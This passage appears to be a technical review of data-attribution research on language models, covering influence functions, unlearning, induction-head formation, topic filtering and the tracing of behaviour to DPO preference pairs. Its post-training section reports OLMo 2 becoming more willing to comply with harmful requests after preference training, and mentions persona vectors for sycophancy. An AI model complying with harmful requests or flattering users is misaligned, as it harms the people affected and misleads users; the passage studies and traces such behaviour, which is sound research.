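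Across the 576 categories, SocialIQA's scores correlated only weakly with those of the other three benchmarks (0.06, 0.09 and 0.22), which correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. Some captions in the paper give 0.53 as the lower end of that range, which is still well above SocialIQA's correlations. Technical documentation was the most influential format for the other three benchmarks, while customer support was the most influential for SocialIQA, followed by documentation and lists of frequently asked questions.

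The most influential category for SocialIQA was customer support about literature, which consists largely of short questions and answers about book clubs. It scored 16.0 standard deviations above average for SocialIQA, but 7.3 below average for MMLU social sciences and 5.8 below for MMLU STEM. The study's project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), reports a score 1.9 standard deviations below average for ARC-Challenge.

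Ai2's article suggests that conversational writing may help reasoning more generally. The results for ARC-Challenge don't support this well. The book-club category had negative scores both for questions the model got right (−0.8) and for those it got wrong (−6.8).

The style of the questions could also explain part of the pattern. Three of the benchmarks consist of exam questions, two of them from the same collection, while SocialIQA describes scenes from daily life. The team ran the same analysis on a sarcasm test and again found positive influence from question-and-answer forums and from writing about social life, but the results were noisier because the test had only 178 questions.

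### Making the model forget

To test the scores, Matlin and colleagues used *unlearning*, further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents while trying to preserve its other abilities. For each topic and benchmark, they applied unlearning to the base model using the 200 documents with the most influence on that benchmark, and compared the result with unlearning random documents from the same topic. With 24 topics and three random seeds, they had 72 comparisons per benchmark. The table gives the median extra loss of accuracy from unlearning the influential documents rather than the random ones.

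| Benchmark | Extra loss (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The result for SocialIQA is clear but small relative to the original model's score of 80.3%. For ARC-Challenge, forgetting random documents did slightly more damage than forgetting influential ones. It's also unclear how many random documents the team used, because the paper describes the two sets as equal in size, while the lab's data page, *Capabilibara* (HCAI-Lab, 2026), lists 1,000 random documents and 200 influential ones.

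The test mainly supports the ranking of documents within a topic. Both sets in each comparison come from the same topic, so the test doesn't confirm that some topics matter more than others. When the team made the model forget 2,000 documents from one topic at a time, Education and Jobs caused the largest average loss across the four benchmarks, even though Literature was the topic most strongly tied to SocialIQA. Forgetting documents drawn at random from the whole corpus did about as much damage as forgetting a typical topic, or more. The evidence that social reasoning depends on a particular part of Dolma 3 is therefore much weaker than the evidence for rankings within a topic.

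### Do the estimates agree with retraining?

Unlearning changes a finished model, and the result may differ from a model trained without the documents. There are good reasons to doubt that influence functions predict how a large network would behave if it were trained without them. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop before that. The standard adjustments that make the Hessian invertible also change what the formula estimates. Two training runs on the same data can also differ by chance, so the effect of removing one document may be too small to measure.

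Influence functions can also miss the effect of a group of documents. If fifty newspapers report the same fact, a well-trained model may predict each report so easily that the report's gradient is close to zero. The fifty scores then add up to almost nothing, even though a model trained without any of the reports might not reproduce the fact.

Grosse and colleagues accept that their influence estimates poorly match the results of retraining, so they instead checked the estimates against how the model would change if it stayed close to its current weights and predictions. Their method passed that test, but they expect it to miss larger changes in training, such as the formation of complex circuits. It could therefore miss data that caused an induction head to form, because that data might have little effect on the weights once the head exists.

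Sindlinger and colleagues tested the scores using small GPT-2-style models that they trained with and without particular data, on up to 5.6 billion tokens. In one case they removed every sentence they could find with a reflexive such as "himself", then trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the second model got wrong. If influence functions work, the removed sentences should rank highly for those items.

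The team ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced a correct sentence than a nearly identical incorrect one. The top-ranked sentences often contained the construction or fact being tested, but the share varied widely. For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the construction. The share was at most 51% for word order in questions and for words like "anymore", and only 30% for reflexives. For facts, it reached 35% in one corpus and 26% in Wikipedia.

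The other sentences were not necessarily all mistakes. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it could still help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, the team counted only sentences that mentioned both names. It had also removed sentences that mentioned just one of them if that name was fairly rare, and some of those may have mattered too. The models were also small, and the team trained each one with a single seed.

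In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the model slightly towards its own output, and also slightly away from it, then measure which training examples become easier or harder to predict. On models with known training data, this did better than earlier methods on measures of influence. But each new output requires another pass over the training examples, whereas TrackStar can reuse its index.

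### Shared words and short sentences

In the smaller model that Grosse and colleagues studied, influence functions mostly found documents with the same words as the answer. This is a common objection to the method, because a text search can find such documents with less compute. The larger model gave more abstract matches, so the bias may weaken with size, but Grosse and colleagues showed this with selected examples rather than by retraining.

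Sindlinger and colleagues found that BM25 had a perfect score for reflexives, where matching a word like "himself" is enough. It equalled the best influence method for word order in questions and did worse on everything else. The comparison on facts was unfair to BM25, however. The correct and incorrect sentences differed only in the answer, such as "France" or "Germany", so BM25 gave similar scores to every sentence that mentioned the answer.

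Chang and colleagues found that their method retrieved long, irrelevant passages unless they corrected for length. But the correction causes a bias toward very short texts. Sindlinger and colleagues used it and found that 22% of the most influential sentences for facts were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." A single name makes up much of such a short text, so it has a large effect on the score.

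Attribution methods can also score well on tests by matching words, if the correct document repeats the words of the question. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark designed partly to avoid this, compares methods on selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. No method was best on all three, and simple alternatives that don't estimate influence were sometimes good enough. Running BM25 on the same documents is therefore a useful check on TrackStar or EK-FAC, and getting nearly the same list from both is a reason for caution.

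### What a sample leaves out

Matlin and colleagues scored about one document in 220, so the most influential document in Dolma 3 is probably not in their sample. They argue that scores for single documents are too noisy to interpret, and that averages over thousands are more stable. Averaging does reduce random errors, but it cannot remove a bias that affects a whole category, such as a tendency to score short texts higher, or texts whose wording resembles the questions.

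Taking equal samples from each category also makes small categories look more important to the model than they are. The team took 10,000 documents from each, although the literature and customer support category contains about 34,000 documents and academic writing about science and technology contains 44 million. Equal samples are fair for comparing the effect of an average document, but they don't show where the model got most of its social reasoning. When the team weighted the categories by their number of tokens, the largest positive contributions to SocialIQA came from technical texts and tutorials. The team had also removed the extra copies of high-quality documents that Olmo 3 trained on, and the weighting would need to include those copies to reflect the real training mix.

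Testing an influence method on a small set of candidates can make it look better than it is. Chang and colleagues had TRAK, an earlier method, pick out the right sentence for a fact from about 300 others. It scored 0.401, where 1 means that the right sentence always comes first. When they gave it all 19.6 million sentences, the score fell to 0.001.

### The cost at pretraining scale

Free software such as Bergson, which both Matlin's and Sindlinger's teams used, and *dattri-LLM* (2026) has made these methods easier to run, but computing the gradients still takes a lot of GPU time. Matlin and colleagues report using roughly 37,000 GPU-hours, of which 20,000 were spent computing gradients for their 10.5 billion sampled tokens. The 576 categories contain about 2.1 trillion tokens, so at the same rate the full set would take about 4 million GPU-hours. Even at one dollar an hour, that would cost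 more than it cost to train Ai2's much larger 32-billion-parameter model.

Once the gradients exist, further questions take little compute. Matlin and colleagues used about 20 GPU-hours to prepare the questions from six benchmarks and ran the scoring on ordinary processors. A public index of gradients for a fully open model could therefore serve many research groups, although each new checkpoint would need its own index.

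*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge data attribution methods by whether they lead to better decisions about pretraining data than other methods that use the same resources. A method that correctly explains what a model learned could still fail that standard, because the documents that most influenced the model may not be the best to add next. For tracing features, agreement with retraining is a more suitable standard, and checking it is practical at a small scale. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU-hours for all their experiments, including the retraining and the failed runs.

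## Retraining with selected data removed or repeated

An influence score predicts how changing the training data would affect a model, so researchers can check it by changing the data and retraining. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* applies this check to parts of a model rather than to its answers. Jianhui Chen, Yuzhang Luo and Liangming Pan scored training text by its influence on individual attention heads in small Pythia models, then retrained the models with the highest-scoring text deleted or repeated.

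### Scoring text by its effect on one head

The method has three stages, ending with retraining. The first is to find the head and the period in which it forms. For induction heads, Chen, Luo and Pan gave the model short random sequences twice in a row. During the second copy, they measured how much attention each head paid to the token that had followed the current one in the first copy. They defined the head's formation window as the period in which this score rose from about 0.1, which is noise, to between 0.4 and 0.5. In the 14-million-parameter model, they analysed steps 1,000 to 1,999 out of 143,000.

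The second stage is to calculate influence. The usual formula combines the gradient of the loss on a training passage with the gradient of the loss on a test answer. The new version is

$$\text{score}(z) = -\,\nabla_h L(z)^\top H_h^{-1}\,\nabla_h f$$

Here $f$ replaces the test loss and measures how well the head performs its function. The subscript $h$ means that the gradients and the Hessian (which they approximate with EK-FAC) are taken only over the head's weights. If the score is positive, giving passage $z$ more weight in training should strengthen the head.

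For induction heads, $f$ is computed on sequences in which a block of random tokens repeats. In "lamp seven river lamp", the token to copy is "seven", because it followed the first "lamp". The function adds up how much the head's own output raises the model's score for the token to copy.

Suppose a head had only two weights and the Hessian made no difference. Raising the first weight by one unit increases $f$ by 2, and raising the second increases it by 1. A passage with the loss gradient (−3, 0) becomes easier to predict as the first weight rises, so training on it raises that weight. Its score is −(−3 × 2) = 6. Training on a passage with the gradient (0, 1) lowers the second weight, so that passage scores −(1 × 1) = −1.

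Ignoring all the other weights takes much less computation, but it misses indirect effects. An induction head relies on a *previous-token head* in an earlier layer, which records the preceding token at each position. The calculation does not count text that helps the induction head only by improving this earlier head. Chen, Luo and Pan chose not to add up influence along the whole path because that would have combined the direct and indirect effects. They scored text for previous-token heads separately, using attention to the preceding token as $f$.

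### Deleting and repeating the top-scoring text

For the smallest model, the researchers scored all 1,024,000 training sequences in the window and selected the top 100,000. Each sequence is about 2,000 tokens long, so it may contain several documents. To delete a sequence, they masked its gradient so it no longer changed the weights. To repeat sequences, they inserted extra copies at a chosen step.

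In four models with 14 to 160 million parameters, deleting the selected sequences delayed or weakened both kinds of head, and repeating those sequences made the heads emerge sooner. Deleting random sequences had almost no effect, and inserting random ones did not speed up the heads' emergence in the same way. The paper gives the selected share as at most 10%, but the 100,000 sequences repeated for the largest model were about 12% of those scored.

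Much of the top-scoring text is barely readable. It includes LaTeX, program code, database records, junk such as "AczgAczgAczg", and XML files with long encoded strings that hardly differ from one entry to the next. This fits the head's role in copying, since a model that can copy will predict the later repeats far better than one that can't.

Counting repeated phrases would find some of the right text, but not the most effective. For comparison, Chen, Luo and Pan inserted other text with the same repeated runs of two and three tokens, also controlling for domain and unpredictability. The text chosen by influence had a stronger effect. Text chosen with the full $f$ also had a stronger effect than text chosen with a simpler version based only on where the head attends, not on what it outputs.

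Text chosen for one induction head affected other induction heads about ten times as much as it affected other kinds of head. The text therefore seems to be a source of the copying mechanism in general rather than of one head. In the 160-million-parameter model, the interventions changed which heads did the copying. One head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger, so a researcher who tracked only that head could wrongly conclude that the model had lost the ability to copy.

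### The heads form anyway

Deletion and repetition had much less effect on how strong the heads became than on when they formed. The scores eventually levelled off at similar values in both cases. Even when the team masked a random 95% of the training sequences in the window, the head's score rose noticeably.

The influential text is spread evenly through the window, even though the induction head's score rises sharply when the head appears. The team replaced the influential sequences from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later in training, and these also worked. They conclude that an induction head builds up steadily as the model sees more text, and that highly repetitive text speeds this up.

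An influential XML file is therefore a causal source only in a limited sense. Removing it along with 100,000 others changes when the head forms, but apparently not whether it forms. If a retraining test stopped too early, a delay could look like prevention. The deletions applied only within the window, so a head that recovered later would have done so while training on ordinary text, which contains the usual amount of repetition.

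To stop induction heads from forming, researchers have to remove the incentive to copy throughout the training text. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, did this with a two-layer model of 3 million parameters. They estimated how strongly each token in the training data affected the induction circuit, and found that the most important tokens mostly repeated phrases from earlier in the same passage. They then changed those tokens' weight in the loss and trained four models at each setting. When the weight was zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. When it was doubled or quadrupled, the heads formed sooner. Models trained with the quadrupled weight often had three induction heads, while the ordinary models had one or two.

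Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a similar test on a much larger, billion-parameter model with Pythia's training settings. They ignored the loss on any token that completed a pair of adjacent tokens already seen in the passage. For example, if a passage mentions "Harry Potter" twice, the second "Potter" does not count toward the loss. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training data.

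After 5,000 steps, the model trained with selected tokens ignored correctly continued repeated random sequences 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens ignored at random, scored 93.5%, so the loss of copying came from which tokens were ignored rather than how many. Only one of the first model's 128 heads ever scored above 80% on the attention test for induction heads, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

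The causal source of induction heads is therefore a pattern that covers almost a third of the text, rather than a set of documents. This helps explain why the heads could still develop with 95% of the sequences masked. In the smallest model's window, the remaining 5% would be about 51,000 sequences, or 100 million tokens. At the rate that Şahin and colleagues measured, a model could predict some 30 million of those tokens by copying.

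### The link with in-context learning

*In-context learning* is a model's use of earlier text to improve its later predictions. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are its main mechanism, and measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. Chen, Luo and Pan used a similar score, but with the average loss on the first 50 tokens as the baseline. The score worsened when deleting data held back the induction heads and improved when repeating data strengthened them. Chen, Luo and Pan present this as direct causal evidence for the proposal, but accept that a hidden factor could have affected both the heads and the score.

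The experiment without copying suggests a narrower conclusion, because Şahin and colleagues' model could still learn tasks from examples in its prompt even though its score got worse during training. Copying alone can improve the score a great deal, since so much of the text repeats. In the tasks, a model given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" has to produce "Cairo", which does not appear in the prompt. Across 34 tasks of this kind, the model without copying averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When prompts that happened to include the right answer in another example were excluded, the model without copying did better than the ordinary model, at 22.1% compared with 15.1%.

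These accuracies are low, and the main results come from one random seed, though two further runs showed similar trends. The results still make it unlikely that all in-context learning requires induction heads. Repetitive text appears to be a source of in-context copying, which is mostly what the score in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reflects.

### Invented text with the same structure

If structure matters more than content, invented text with the right structure should also work. Chen, Luo and Pan had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, describe the templates of the 2,000 most influential sequences for the smallest model. DeepSeek-V3 found about 900 templates and wrote programs that generated new text from each one. The team then inserted this text while the heads were forming.

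| Model | Sequences inserted | Head score without them | Head score with them | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12.3% |
| 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | +10.8% |
| 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | +15.8% |
| 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | +9.84% |

The team measured these scores at the end of each window. The heads in the other experiments ended up about equally strong, so the gains probably reflect earlier formation rather than a lasting difference. Templates from the 160-million-parameter model itself raised its score by only 2.56%. The team sees this as a sign that small models can guide the training of larger ones, but it is a single comparison.

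In the smallest model, the invented text worked better than the most influential real text when the team inserted up to 50,000 sequences. With 100,000, the real text worked better, perhaps because the templates could not produce enough variety. The invented text contributed to the same head even though none of it was in the Pile. A list of influential documents for an induction head is therefore best read as examples of a pattern.

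### Larger models and other kinds of feature

Scoring text for one head scales fairly well with model size. It took 11.6 GPU-hours for the smallest Pythia model and 384 for OLMo 2 7B, 33 times as many for about 500 times the parameters. Retraining OLMo 2 would have taken too much compute, so Chen, Luo and Pan only inspected its top-scoring text. They found alphabetical word lists ("embassy embattled embedded"), lists of user names, monthly figures and web page code. They suggest that larger models respond to a more abstract kind of repetition, in which the format recurs while the words change. But OLMo 2 was also trained on a different corpus from Pythia, so the difference may come from the available text rather than model size.

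The results for SAE features are even more preliminary. The top-scoring text for one feature in a Pythia model was full of LaTeX, and for another it was full of line breaks. Text that merely activates these features would probably look similar, so retraining is needed to tell whether the top-scoring text produced them. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) applies the approach to finetuning. It models a chatbot's tendency to refuse requests as a simple formula over a few labelled SAE features, then estimates how each finetuning example changes that formula.

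### When does a feature have particular sources?

In an earlier study of image classifiers, *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) also looked for a small set of critical examples and found none. The concepts they studied were snakes and boundaries between finely detailed and smooth areas, such as fur against a plain background. To test whether a network had learned a concept, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to detect the concept from the network's activations. They ranked the training images by influence on the probe's predictions, removed the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and retrained the networks. New probes detected both concepts about as well as before. The researchers concluded that concept learning is "diffuse", meaning that it draws on many examples without depending on any few of them.

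The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on induction heads. Konz and colleagues removed images from the network's training data but not from the probe's, which still included more than 2,000 snakes. A probe could learn to recognise snakes from the network's general features for scales and curves, even if the network had seen few snakes. For the other concept they had only 20 test images, so accuracy could change only in steps of five percentage points. The test for induction heads avoids both problems because it needs no probe and can use any number of random sequences.

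When training data leaves two solutions almost equally good, relatively unusual examples can determine which one a network learns. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets. The training data left out strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so a model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. Of 100 models, most learned to count and some learned to check the nesting. The researchers then added strings that were correctly nested apart from extra closing brackets at the end, and all 100 models learned to count. Both rules reject these strings, so the strings don't show which rule is right, but they are harder to handle by checking the nesting.

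A feature's sources can also seem diffuse because the experimenter deleted the wrong unit of text. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* describes how Coalson and colleagues looked for the sources of toxic output in a small model trained on web text. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by a third but made the model noticeably worse in general. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and with odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers instead penalised about 2% of the tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. Penalising a token is stronger than deleting it, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, if deleting documents fails to remove a behaviour, that is weak evidence that no particular text was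 responsible.

Whether a feature has particular sources probably depends on how much of the corpus could have produced it. An induction head helps predict nearly a third of all tokens, so no single passage is essential to it. By contrast, a model trained without the few passages that mention an obscure star would probably fail to name its constellation. For features between these extremes, a researcher could delete more and more of the relevant text and see when the feature stops forming. A list of documents describes the source fairly well if the feature disappears after a hundred passages are deleted, but a corpus count is better if the feature survives until a whole type of text is gone.

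### Filtering out a whole subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested removal at a much larger scale. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, which amounted to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

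The filtered models did no better than chance on biothreat questions when they had to judge each possible answer separately, though their general knowledge was about as good as the unfiltered model's. O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the biothreat knowledge was absent or only hidden. In models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed after pretraining, the suppression soon failed, even when the researchers finetuned them on unrelated Wikipedia articles. The filtered models did not recover the knowledge this way, and they resisted 10,000 steps of finetuning on biothreat-related papers. This check would be useful in any deletion experiment, because a feature that returns after a little unrelated training was probably never removed.

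The filtered models could still answer biothreat questions when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Filtering had removed facts, but the models could still learn from the remaining 90% of the documents how to find and use information in a passage.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge because such knowledge comes from a small subset of documents. Other studies found that removing toxic text did not reliably make models safer, which the team suspects is because a tendency such as toxicity does not depend on precise knowledge. They present this as speculation, and their experiment cannot settle it. They removed the whole subject at once, so the result does not show which documents mattered or how few they needed to remove. They also tested the models' answers rather than their features. Other researchers could compare the features,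 because the team published both the filtered and the unfiltered models. But the team withheld the removed documents as a precaution, which makes it harder to trace a missing feature to particular texts.

### Why an exact rerun needs the data order, the code and the seeds

O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on the same number of tokens as the unfiltered one. This took slightly more than one pass through the filtered data, so the filtered models also differed in having seen some documents twice. The repetition hardly matters when the effect of filtering is so large, but it could easily obscure the effect of removing a few documents on one feature.

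Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two questions that studies of data attribution often confuse: how an example would typically affect a model if developers shuffled the data and trained again, and how it affected one particular model in the run that actually took place. The answers can differ because later data tends to have more influence on the finished model. Someone tracing a feature in a published OLMo model is usually asking the second question, and a rerun can answer it only if everything except the chosen data stays the same.

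The order of the data matters because a reshuffled rerun would put different text in the thousand steps during which an induction head forms. Deleting a document can also disturb the order by accident, because documents run end to end in the training sequences and removing one shifts all the text after it. Masking the gradient or the loss, as was done by Chen, Luo and Pan and also by Şahin and colleagues, leaves everything else in place.

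The seed sets the starting weights, which may partly determine where a mechanism forms. Şahin and colleagues took an untrained model and fed its later layers the output of a trained model's early layer, which carried information about previous tokens. The highest induction score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the five strongest in the fully trained model with the same starting weights. With a different seed, induction might develop in different heads. In the bracket experiment, some models learned to count and others to check the nesting, although they differed only in their seeds and the order of the same training data.

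Training code can determine which text a model learns from. Olmo 3's code masks highly repetitive sequences, so the model probably learned little from text like "AczgAczgAczg". A model retrained with different code might learn from such text, and its induction heads might then form earlier than the original's.

Pythia's release includes the original data order, settings and seeds, which Chen, Luo and Pan used to retrain the models from scratch. They saved checkpoints more often, because the published ones were too far apart to show the heads forming. Their experiments took about 800 GPU-hours in total. Results from an exact rerun apply to only one model, though. To find out whether the same text matters in general, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with other seeds. They would also need some reruns with nothing removed, to measure how much the feature varies by chance.

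## Tracing behaviour changes to post-training data

Repeating post-training costs much less than repeating pretraining because the datasets are much smaller. Olmo 3's developers pretrained it on trillions of tokens, but the preference data for its instruction-following version contains only about 260,000 examples. They also released checkpoints from just before and just after preference training. If the earlier checkpoint refuses a request and the later one complies, something in the preference training changed the behaviour, although the effect of any example also depends on what the model had already learned.

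### How preference training works

A preference dataset consists of prompts, each with a chosen answer and a rejected one. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the training program makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model from before this stage as a reference. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, it computes

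$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability that the frozen copy gives to it. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains that DPO is a maximum likelihood estimate under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. This means that $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ is the predicted probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer, and training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

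When training starts, the two models are identical, so $\Delta$ is 0, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, $\Delta$ is log 4, or about 1.39. With $\beta = 1$, $\sigma$ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

The model therefore learns from whatever distinguishes the two answers. If both refuse, the model learns little from the pair about whether to refuse. If the chosen answers tend to contain more links, the model may learn to add links, even though nobody wanted that. To trace a change in behaviour, researchers can look for pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differ in the same way as the model's answers before and after training.

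### Matching a change in behaviour to training pairs

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a change in OLMo 2 7B's behaviour to its post-training data. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had refused before. They measured the change on 120 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, with 100 answers to each prompt and GPT-5-mini as the judge. The change was larger in OLMo 2 32B. The behaviour arose from Ai2's ordinary training, whereas most tests of attribution methods use bad examples that researchers have planted.

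For prompts that the two checkpoints answered differently, Xiao and Aranguri ran both answers through the earlier checkpoint and averaged the activations over each answer. They subtracted the average for the earlier checkpoint's answer from the average for the later one's. This gave a *behaviour difference vector*, and they averaged 150 of these into a single probe, $p$. They then calculated a *datapoint difference vector*, $d$, for each training pair in the same way, by subtracting the rejected answer's activations from the chosen answer's. Finally, they ranked the pairs by cosine similarity:

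$$\cos(p,d) = \frac{p\cdot d}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Suppose each activation consisted of only two numbers and the probe was (3, 4). A training pair with the difference (6, 8) scores 1, because it points in the same direction. A pair with (4, −3) scores 0, and one with (−3, −4) scores −1, because it trains the model in the opposite direction.

The actual scores ranged from 0.59 to −0.63. In one of the highest-scoring pairs, the chosen answer was a poem mocking a public figure's appearance and the rejected answer was a refusal to write it. In one of the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen answer was a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme and the rejected answer was the critique. The dataset therefore contained examples favouring compliance and examples favouring refusal, and the model became more compliant on the requests in this study.

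Xiao and Aranguri also added the probe to the earlier checkpoint's activations. This made the model comply with the kind of request they were studying but barely changed its answers to other harmful requests, so the probe evidently captured something fairly specific to the behaviour.

### Retraining with the suspect pairs changed

They then altered the dataset of 378,000 pairs and repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint.

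| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful responses | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests; slightly lower mathematics scores |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change in mathematics scores |

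The first result is good evidence of a causal source, because Xiao and Aranguri changed only the data. But the source is broad. It made up 8% of the dataset, and more than a third of the behaviour remained after its removal. The probe was also worse than two other methods at finding a small number of important pairs. When they deleted 3,000 pairs, the fewest they tried, choosing the pairs with an LLM judge or a gradient-based method reduced the behaviour more than choosing them with the probe.

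Swapping labels trains the model towards the opposite preference, so it should have a larger effect than deletion even if the ranking is no more accurate. Xiao and Aranguri suspect that many of the pairs were mislabelled, which is plausible given how Ai2 built the dataset. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The best answer became the chosen one, and another picked at random became the rejected one. If the grader rewarded doing what the prompt asked, it could have rated a harmful answer above a refusal.

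*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) tests whether scoring individual pairs helps when some are deliberately mislabelled. The study corrupted 20% or 40% of the pairs in another preference dataset by mixing up answers and flipping labels. Dropping pairs with negative scores gave better results during training than ordinary DPO, and the advantage grew with the amount of corruption.

The result for the four source models is harder to interpret. For each ranking method, Xiao and Aranguri picked the four models with the largest share of their chosen answers among the top 3,000 pairs. The four models differed between methods, and the 84% appears to be for the most effective set. This change also probably removed far more data, since about 37% of the pairs would include an answer from at least one of the four if all 20 models had contributed equally. So the larger reduction does not show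 that the source model is a more precise explanation than the individual pairs.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues that DPO is more likely to teach incidental differences between two models if all the answers in the preference data come from that pair. In its experiments, a model trained on such data became better at telling chosen answers from rejected ones without a matching improvement in performance. Some of the preference data in Dolci, Olmo 3's post-training collection, pairs answers from a stronger Qwen model with answers from a weaker one, so it could have the same problem.

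### What the comparison of costs leaves out

Scoring the whole dataset with the probe took about 12 hours on one H100 processor and cost roughly $30. The gradient-based method, adapted from LESS, took 128 hours and cost $320, and the LLM judge cost $500. Xiao and Aranguri therefore describe the probe as ten times cheaper once built.

Finding the 150 prompts took substantial extra work. The researchers started with 8,000 and used GPT-5-mini to score 3.2 million responses, about four times as many as the judge needed to score for the whole dataset. The gradient-based method used the same prompts, but the judge did not need them, so the judge could well take less work overall for a single investigation. A less exacting search for prompts would narrow the gap.

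Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find changes in behaviour without choosing one in advance. They compared random user prompts with random training pairs and grouped the similarities. The groups included changes in formatting, wordier greetings and more compliance with harmful requests. In one group of harmful prompts, the model had moved away from refusing, even though the related training pairs had refusals as their chosen answers. Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that this technique alone would have led them to the behaviour they studied.

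### From influence functions to a simple projection

Comparing activations may look like a rule of thumb, but it is related to the influence function. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, explain the connection. An ordinary influence function estimates an example's effect on one particular answer, and so tends to favour examples that share words with that answer. They replaced the answer with a direction $v$ in the model's activations, such as a probe or an SAE feature. If $a(x)$ stands for the activations on a test prompt $x$, the strength of the concept is $f_v(x) = v\cdot a(x)$, and the influence of a training example $z$ is

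$$\text{score}(z) = -\,\nabla f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

With this sign convention, a positive score means that giving $z$ more weight would strengthen the concept. $L$ is the loss, and $H$ is the Hessian, which describes how the rest of the data constrains the model's weights.

Let $J(x)$ be a table of how much each activation on $x$ changes when each weight changes, and let $g(z)$ be the gradient of the loss on $z$ with respect to the activations. By the chain rule, $\nabla f_v(x) = J(x)^\top v$ and $\nabla L(z) = J(z)^\top g(z)$, so

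$$\text{score}(z) = -\,v^\top J(x)\,H^{-1}J(z)^\top g(z)$$

Two approximations simplify this. Setting $H$ to the identity ignores the constraints from the rest of the data. Setting $J(x)J(z)^\top$ to the identity as well assumes that a push on the activations for $z$ carries over unchanged to $x$. The test prompt then disappears from the formula:

$$\text{score}(z) \approx -\,v\cdot g(z)$$

Training moves the activations against the gradient $g(z)$, which should be roughly away from those for the answer the model would have given and towards those for the training answer. Replacing $-g(z)$ with that difference gives the *projection difference*, and dropping the model's own answer gives the even simpler *vector filter*:

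$$v\cdot\left[a(\text{training answer}) - a(\text{own answer})\right], \qquad v\cdot a(\text{training answer})$$

Suppose $v$ is (0.6, 0.8) and a training answer has activations (2, 3). The vector filter gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. If the model's own answer has activations (1, 1), the projection difference is 3.6 − 1.4 = 2.2. If the model would have written the same answer as the training example, the projection difference is 0, but the vector filter still gives 3.6. The vector filter can therefore flag examples that would teach the model nothing new.

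The projection difference comes from work on *persona vectors* by Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025). A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). To calculate one, researchers instruct a model to show the trait and then to do the opposite, and subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first. Chen and colleagues used these vectors to find finetuning examples that would push a model towards a trait. Xiao and Aranguri used much the same score, but with the rejected answer in place of the model's own and with a cosine, which removes the effect of vector length.

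The derivation makes the shortcuts reasonable but doesn't guarantee that they work. The assumption about $J(x)J(z)^\top$ is especially strong when the training example and the test prompt are about different subjects.

### How well do the shortcuts work?

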